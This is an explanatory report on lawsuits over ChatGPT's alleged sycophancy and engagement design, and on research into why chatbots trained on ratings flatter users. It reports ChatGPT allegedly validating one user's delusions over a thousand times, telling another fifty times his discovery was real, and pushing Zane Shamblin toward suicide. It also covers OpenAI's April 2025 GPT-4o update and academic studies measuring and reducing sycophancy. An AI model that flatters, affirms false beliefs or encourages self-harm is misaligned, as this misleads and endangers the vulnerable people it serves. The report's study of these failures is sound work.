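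OpenAI can't argue that its users signed up for make-believe, which was Character.AI's best defense of human-like talk. But the lack of age checks and protections for children, the alleged defects that fit most easily on the design side of Conway's distinction, does little to support a claim involving a 30-year-old user. ChatGPT's general usefulness also helps OpenAI, because a California jury may weigh a design's benefits against its dangers. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the jury should compare a flattering ChatGPT with a less flattering one, rather than with no ChatGPT at all, when it weighs those benefits.

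Jacob Irwin's complaint has the clearest evidence of sycophancy of any in these suits. Irwin, a cybersecurity worker on the autism spectrum, had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly for code. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), his lawyers say he began testing theories of physics on it in April 2025 and came to believe he had discovered faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT allegedly told him that his paper "holds up shockingly well" and praised him more when he doubted himself. He sent 1,460 messages over 21 and 22 May, and spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals that summer.

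In 2024, Bergman's lawyers had cited a bot that told a story about Montana against instructions. In this case, a user allegedly asked whether something false was true, and the model repeatedly answered yes while he became ill.

Causation is also better supported in Irwin's case than in Sewell's, though not settled. The lawyers say Irwin had no psychiatric history, and a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". Sewell's therapist did not know he was using Character.AI. But Irwin had been through a painful breakup the previous December, and a note that ChatGPT saved about him mentions "deep depression". People in a manic state may also write a great deal, so the 1,460 messages could be a symptom as much as a cause.

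His lawyers describe four features that they say deepened his dependence:

- Persistent memory. ChatGPT saves details about a user and draws on them later, and OpenAI turned the function on by default. When Irwin came back in July after time in hospital, it allegedly greeted him as "you glorious maniac".
- Human-like empathy. It says "I understand" and "I'm here for you", and keeps up the continuity of a human relationship.
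- Sycophancy. It mirrors and affirms what the user believes. The lawyers count at least 1,298 messages that validated his delusions, without explaining how they counted.
- Prompts to continue. It allegedly favoured replies that drew out the conversation, especially when he talked about his feelings.

The claim that memory is a design defect is the easiest of these to defend, because memory is a storage function with a default setting that OpenAI could change without rewriting any of ChatGPT's replies. Oddly, the lawyers define it as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which is a different thing. The empathy section is thin. It doesn't tie its sample phrases to any of Irwin's chats, and its passage on the immature brains of teenagers and young adults has little to do with a man of 30. As for the prompts to continue the conversation, the lawyers infer OpenAI's purpose from the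 replies themselves.

Sycophancy appears throughout the story, but the formal design-defect claim does not mention it. That claim lists conflicting instructions to the model, the lack of an automatic way to end conversations, and "engagement-maximizing features" that create dependency. A jury could count sycophancy among those features. The omission may be deliberate, since a missing stop function is much easier to present as a product defect than a habit of agreeing is.

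The lawyers argue that since ChatGPT already refuses, on copyright grounds, to provide the full text of a recent book, OpenAI could also have designed it to end a conversation that feeds a delusion. Delusions are harder to detect than requests for a whole book, because a delusion about physics can look a lot like a novelist's notes or an amateur's hobby. But OpenAI could have detected 1,460 messages in two days without assessing the physics. A forced break after that much use would have been simple to build, and it would count as design under almost any test a judge might adopt.

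Two pieces of the lawyers' evidence should carry little weight. Irwin's mother asked ChatGPT to assess what had gone wrong, and it listed failures of its own, including "over-accommodation of unreality". If the model is as sycophantic as the lawyers say, it would produce such a list for an upset mother whether or not the list was accurate. The lawyers also attribute to OpenAI a study in which sycophantic models left people more convinced that they were in the right. Myra Cheng of Stanford and other academic researchers wrote the study, so it is not an admission by OpenAI.

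### Shamblin and the later suits

Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, had started using ChatGPT for help with homework, according to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm that wrote about the case for technology developers. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from other people. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists much the same features as Irwin's lawyers: tracking of past conversations, mirrored emotions, follow-ups that prolong a chat, and replies full of affection and flattery.

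His parents' worst allegation is that in a final exchange lasting hours, ChatGPT pushed him towards suicide and repeatedly asked whether it was time. A model that only agreed with its user would not do that, so the allegation fits emotional dependence and failed crisis safeguards better than sycophancy. His parents are also the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Sam Altman of manslaughter. The suit is civil, and they use the accusation to support a claim that breaking a criminal law is itself proof of negligence.

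The 2026 suits still concern GPT-4o but allege more kinds of harm. In a complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2026), the plaintiff Winters objects to several hundred messages, including one that told a user they were "nowhere near" the point that leads to becoming bedbound. In Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), Michael Lines's lawyers plead negligent undertaking, the theory that anyone who takes on a protective task, even voluntarily, must do it with reasonable care. That theory could be useful against a company that promotes its own safeguards. In *Habib v. OpenAI*, the October 2026 suit, the user was 15, which could revive arguments about protecting minors that most of the 2025 plaintiffs can't use.

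### OpenAI's defences and the coordinated proceeding

In its November 2025 answer to the *Raine* complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam Raine's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. It cited terms that prohibit minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. A misuse defence is harder to make against Irwin because he asked a chatbot about physics.

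Irwin's lawyers expect OpenAI to rely on its contract with him as well. They say the terms require arbitration and cap damages at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. They argue that the terms are void because the sign-up screen mentions them only in faint type above a large black "Continue" button. But the screen they describe dates from October 2025, and Irwin began using ChatGPT in 2023, so it doesn't show what he saw.

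No court had ruled on these defences when Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve cases in a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, on 3 February 2026. *Order Re* (Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, 2026) covers the seven November suits, *Raine* and four newer cases. Bergman's side had asked for coordination, and OpenAI supported it. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in one of the newer cases, opposed it.

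Murphy recommended San Francisco as the venue and halted the cases until a coordination judge took over. The halt covered challenges to the complaints, in which OpenAI would normally argue that ChatGPT is not a product. Murphy did not decide whether it is one, although the proceeding's official title is "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The coordination judge will not be bound by Conway, who applied Florida law, or by Judge Kuhl, who held in the California social media cases that a platform is not a product.

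## What research and company records show about sycophancy, engagement and human-likeness

The complaints quote many chatbot replies, but the plaintiffs still have to trace those replies to choices the companies made. The most likely cause of sycophancy is the way companies train chatbots on people's ratings.

### How ratings teach a model to agree

A language model first learns to predict text. The developer turns it into a chatbot by training it on examples of good answers and then on a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to raise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in this last stage the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

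People can't rate every answer, so developers commonly train a second model to predict their ratings. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick one. If the second model scores the answers A and B, the usual formula puts the probability that a rater picks the first at 1/(1 + e^(B−A)), and training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. For example, if a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and raters choose the agreeable answer over an otherwise equal one 55 per cent of the time, the second model will score the agreeable answer about 0.2 points higher. That difference is small, but it can apply in every conversation, so training pushes the chatbot, without anyone having asked for it, towards agreeing with users.

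Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters have this preference. They took published ratings from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs. They estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning, other things being equal. Matching the user's beliefs and being truthful both helped somewhat, and these two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

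The effect looks less consistent in newer work. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three sets of ratings and separates cases where the user's claim was valid from cases where it wasn't. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect varied between the sets, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. So training on ratings doesn't automatically produce a sycophantic chatbot. The Texas lawyers who blamed "preference alignment" for J.F.'s chats proposed a plausible mechanism, but to show that it operated at Character.AI, they would still need the company's own ratings and the weight it gave them.

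### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how an update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

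Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update.

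By Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI added the details about the reward signal and the testers, and called the launch the wrong decision.

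This is much better evidence for a plaintiff than anything about training in the Character.AI complaints. OpenAI itself names a design choice, says it probably made the product more sycophantic, and lists mental health and emotional over-reliance among the possible dangers. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a general effect. That somewhat helps Jacob Irwin's lawyers, who plead memory as a defect.

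But the withdrawn version was available for only a few days. Most of the conversations in the lawsuits took place before or after that, so the plaintiffs also need evidence about earlier and later versions. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. They report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not restore a still earlier version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

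The reporters and OpenAI also differ on what the company knew. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If messages from that channel exist, they would matter a great deal to a negligence or failure-to-warn claim.

### Did engagement decide it?

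In a statement published by Tech Justice Law, Bergman says OpenAI put "engagement metrics over human safety". The reporting partly supports him. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI then released. OpenAI says such tests measure "usage patterns", among other things.

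Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings pushed GPT-4o towards flattery during training, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained it to lengthen conversations. The company considered return visits later, when it chose between finished versions of the model. This is still engagement optimisation, but a milder kind than the lawyers allege, which is that ChatGPT favoured replies that prolonged a conversation.

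In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. The company says it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows ChatGPT is useful. That may be true, but someone who can't stop talking to ChatGPT about a delusion counts as a daily user, just like someone who checks a recipe every evening.

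Two months later Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. His message to staff linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Their sources on the memo and the A/B test are mostly anonymous, so a jury would need to see the documents or hear from the witnesses.

### Allan Brooks's 300 hours

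Brooks, a 48-year-old corporate recruiter in Ontario, is one of the three living plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits. He alleges that ChatGPT was a "resource tool" for more than two years and then, without warning, drew him into delusions (Fortune, 2025). He came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Tech Justice Law Project says he spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT over 21 days, or over 14 hours a day, and withdrew from his family and his business. It also says he contacted many people about the discovery at the chatbot's urging and badly damaged his reputation.

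Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, obtained the entire transcript from Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Fortune (2025) reported in an article on Adler's analysis that the transcript runs to more than a million words. Garcia's lawyers, by contrast, have some of Sewell Setzer's chats only in edited form.

Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and at one point asked whether it was just hyping him up. ChatGPT told him more than fifty times that the discovery was real, according to a review by psychiatrists Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. These replies, like those Irwin alleges, are sycophancy in the strict sense. A fuller measure would also count the times ChatGPT expressed doubt.

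The Logic reports that Brooks began discussing his equation shortly after OpenAI withdrew the April update, and the 21 days fell in May. If OpenAI's timeline is right, he was talking to the restored version, which OpenAI had described as more balanced, so the update does not easily explain his case. His lawyers can use that, since it suggests that the fault remained after OpenAI restored the earlier version.

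Brooks's case bears on causation because he had no history of mental illness and broke free of his belief that he had made a great discovery with the help of Google's Gemini. Gemini's help suggests that a competing chatbot could give a sounder answer to the same idea, although its answer presumably didn't follow three weeks of shared enthusiasm. OpenAI told Canadian Lawyer, for its article *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*, that it trains ChatGPT to recognise mental or emotional distress and to de-escalate. That safeguard could miss someone with a belief like Brooks's, because he may not seem distressed.

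### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to test how sycophancy affects people in general, which one transcript can't show. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, is the published version of the research that Irwin's lawyers wrongly attributed to OpenAI.

The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do. Across more than 11,000 prompts, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members judge who is at fault in a dispute. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. That figure depends on Reddit's verdicts being right, though the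 result held up when the researchers used other judges.

Then they ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in one of those disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. Participants rated themselves on a seven-point scale.

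| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants were randomly assigned to the replies, so the type of reply caused these differences. The effect was smallest in the most realistic setting, but it still appeared after a single conversation. People also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and rated their willingness to use it again about 13 per cent higher. This is the commercial incentive Bergman alleges, and the participants had no stake in his lawsuits.

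"Dependence" in the paper's title means this trust and willingness to return. The emotional dependence in Sewell's journal is much more severe. The participants were Americans with an average age of 38, and the researchers chose low-stakes conflicts to protect them. An experiment that matched Sewell's case would be unethical.

The first two experiments also tested human-like design. When Cheng and colleagues made the reply warm and human-like instead of neutral and machine-like, people's judgments of the dispute did not change significantly. People trusted the writer less when they thought it was an AI, but the reply swayed them just as much.

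That result weakens the defence that a disclaimer protects users, because knowing that a machine wrote the advice did not help. Garcia's own proposals include better disclaimers and a bot that admits to being an AI, but these may also do little against sycophancy, even if they help against fake therapists. The result also suggests that a friendly tone alone doesn't distort judgment, at least when someone reads one reply. Months of nightly roleplay with a character could have a different effect.

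### Warmth changes the answers

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports a more direct link between the two alleged defects. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make each one warmer while keeping its meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

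The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and it also widened when the user expressed sadness.

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's score fell on one test, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

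The method is somewhat circular, because the researchers made models warmer partly through "validating language", and a model that learns to validate users' feelings may well also validate their factual claims. However, a developer who wants a supportive chatbot would probably use much the same methods. The study tested models, not people, and did not involve names, voices, typing dots or a romantic character.

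Together, the two studies suggest that a warm manner is dangerous because of how it changes the answers. Cheng and colleagues found that changing the tone while keeping the message did not sway readers, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warmer made their answers worse. These findings help a plaintiff trace false agreement to a design decision, and they undermine Judge Conway's separation of mannerisms from content.

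### Heavy use, loneliness and comfort

OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied emotional attachment in late 2024. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and their conversations had more emotional content.

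This is only a correlation, because participants decided how much to use ChatGPT, and loneliness may have led some to use it more. The account of Sewell's decline has the same problem. The researchers had expected the human-like voice mode to matter, but it made no difference, which counts against the complaint about realistic voices. However, ChatGPT was not speaking as a fictional lover, and neither this trial nor the other experiments tested children or Character.AI.

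Some people say that human-like chatbots help them. Adler told the reporters that users of Replika, an app for creating AI friends, had written in online forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". They wrote this in distress after the app began charging for erotic messages. Their posts are evidence of both comfort and dependence, and they can't show whether the users would have been better or worse off without the app. Still, a California jury applying the risk-benefit test would have to give such testimony some weight.

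### Can companies make a less sycophantic chatbot?

In May 2025, experts told Fortune (2025) that small adjustments might help but that a full solution would require deeper changes to training.

OpenAI's GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But it still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, the kind at issue in Brooks's case and most of the others.

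OpenAI also published estimates that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has warned that companies tend to publish material that reflects well on them. The estimates also don't show how many of these people were ill before they started using ChatGPT.

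Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend, and Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. By mid-October Altman said that ChatGPT could be a friend again, and customers can now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". In court, OpenAI could present this reaction as a drawback of the safer design. A plaintiff would answer that users may lose nothing of value when flattery stops, even though the company loses revenue; each side could be right about different users.

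UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that how a user phrases a message, including how certain they sound, affects how sycophantic the answer is. It also proposed a simple strategy to reduce sycophancy.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, in a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on a single chip. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They scored the rest by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each one closed. In two sycophancy runs that served as comparisons for a later test, the best methods closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. A model that originally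 resisted false beliefs half the time would then resist them roughly 62 or 65 per cent of the time.

The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to a larger model. In a separate trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent across all ten faults, against 72 per cent for the released model. So a substantial reduction can take relatively few training examples. But the agents' conversations in the behavioural tests lasted at most five turns, and the researchers did not check whether the models became less pleasant to talk to, which was the complaint users made about GPT-5.

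Chen and colleagues point out that almost all the methods for reducing sycophancy the agents proposed build on a 2023 technique, in which a developer trains a model on artificial examples of answers that don't give way to the user's opinion. This weakens any objection by OpenAI that a method from 2026 doesn't prove what was feasible when the company released GPT-4o in May 2024. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI launched the April 2025 update without one.
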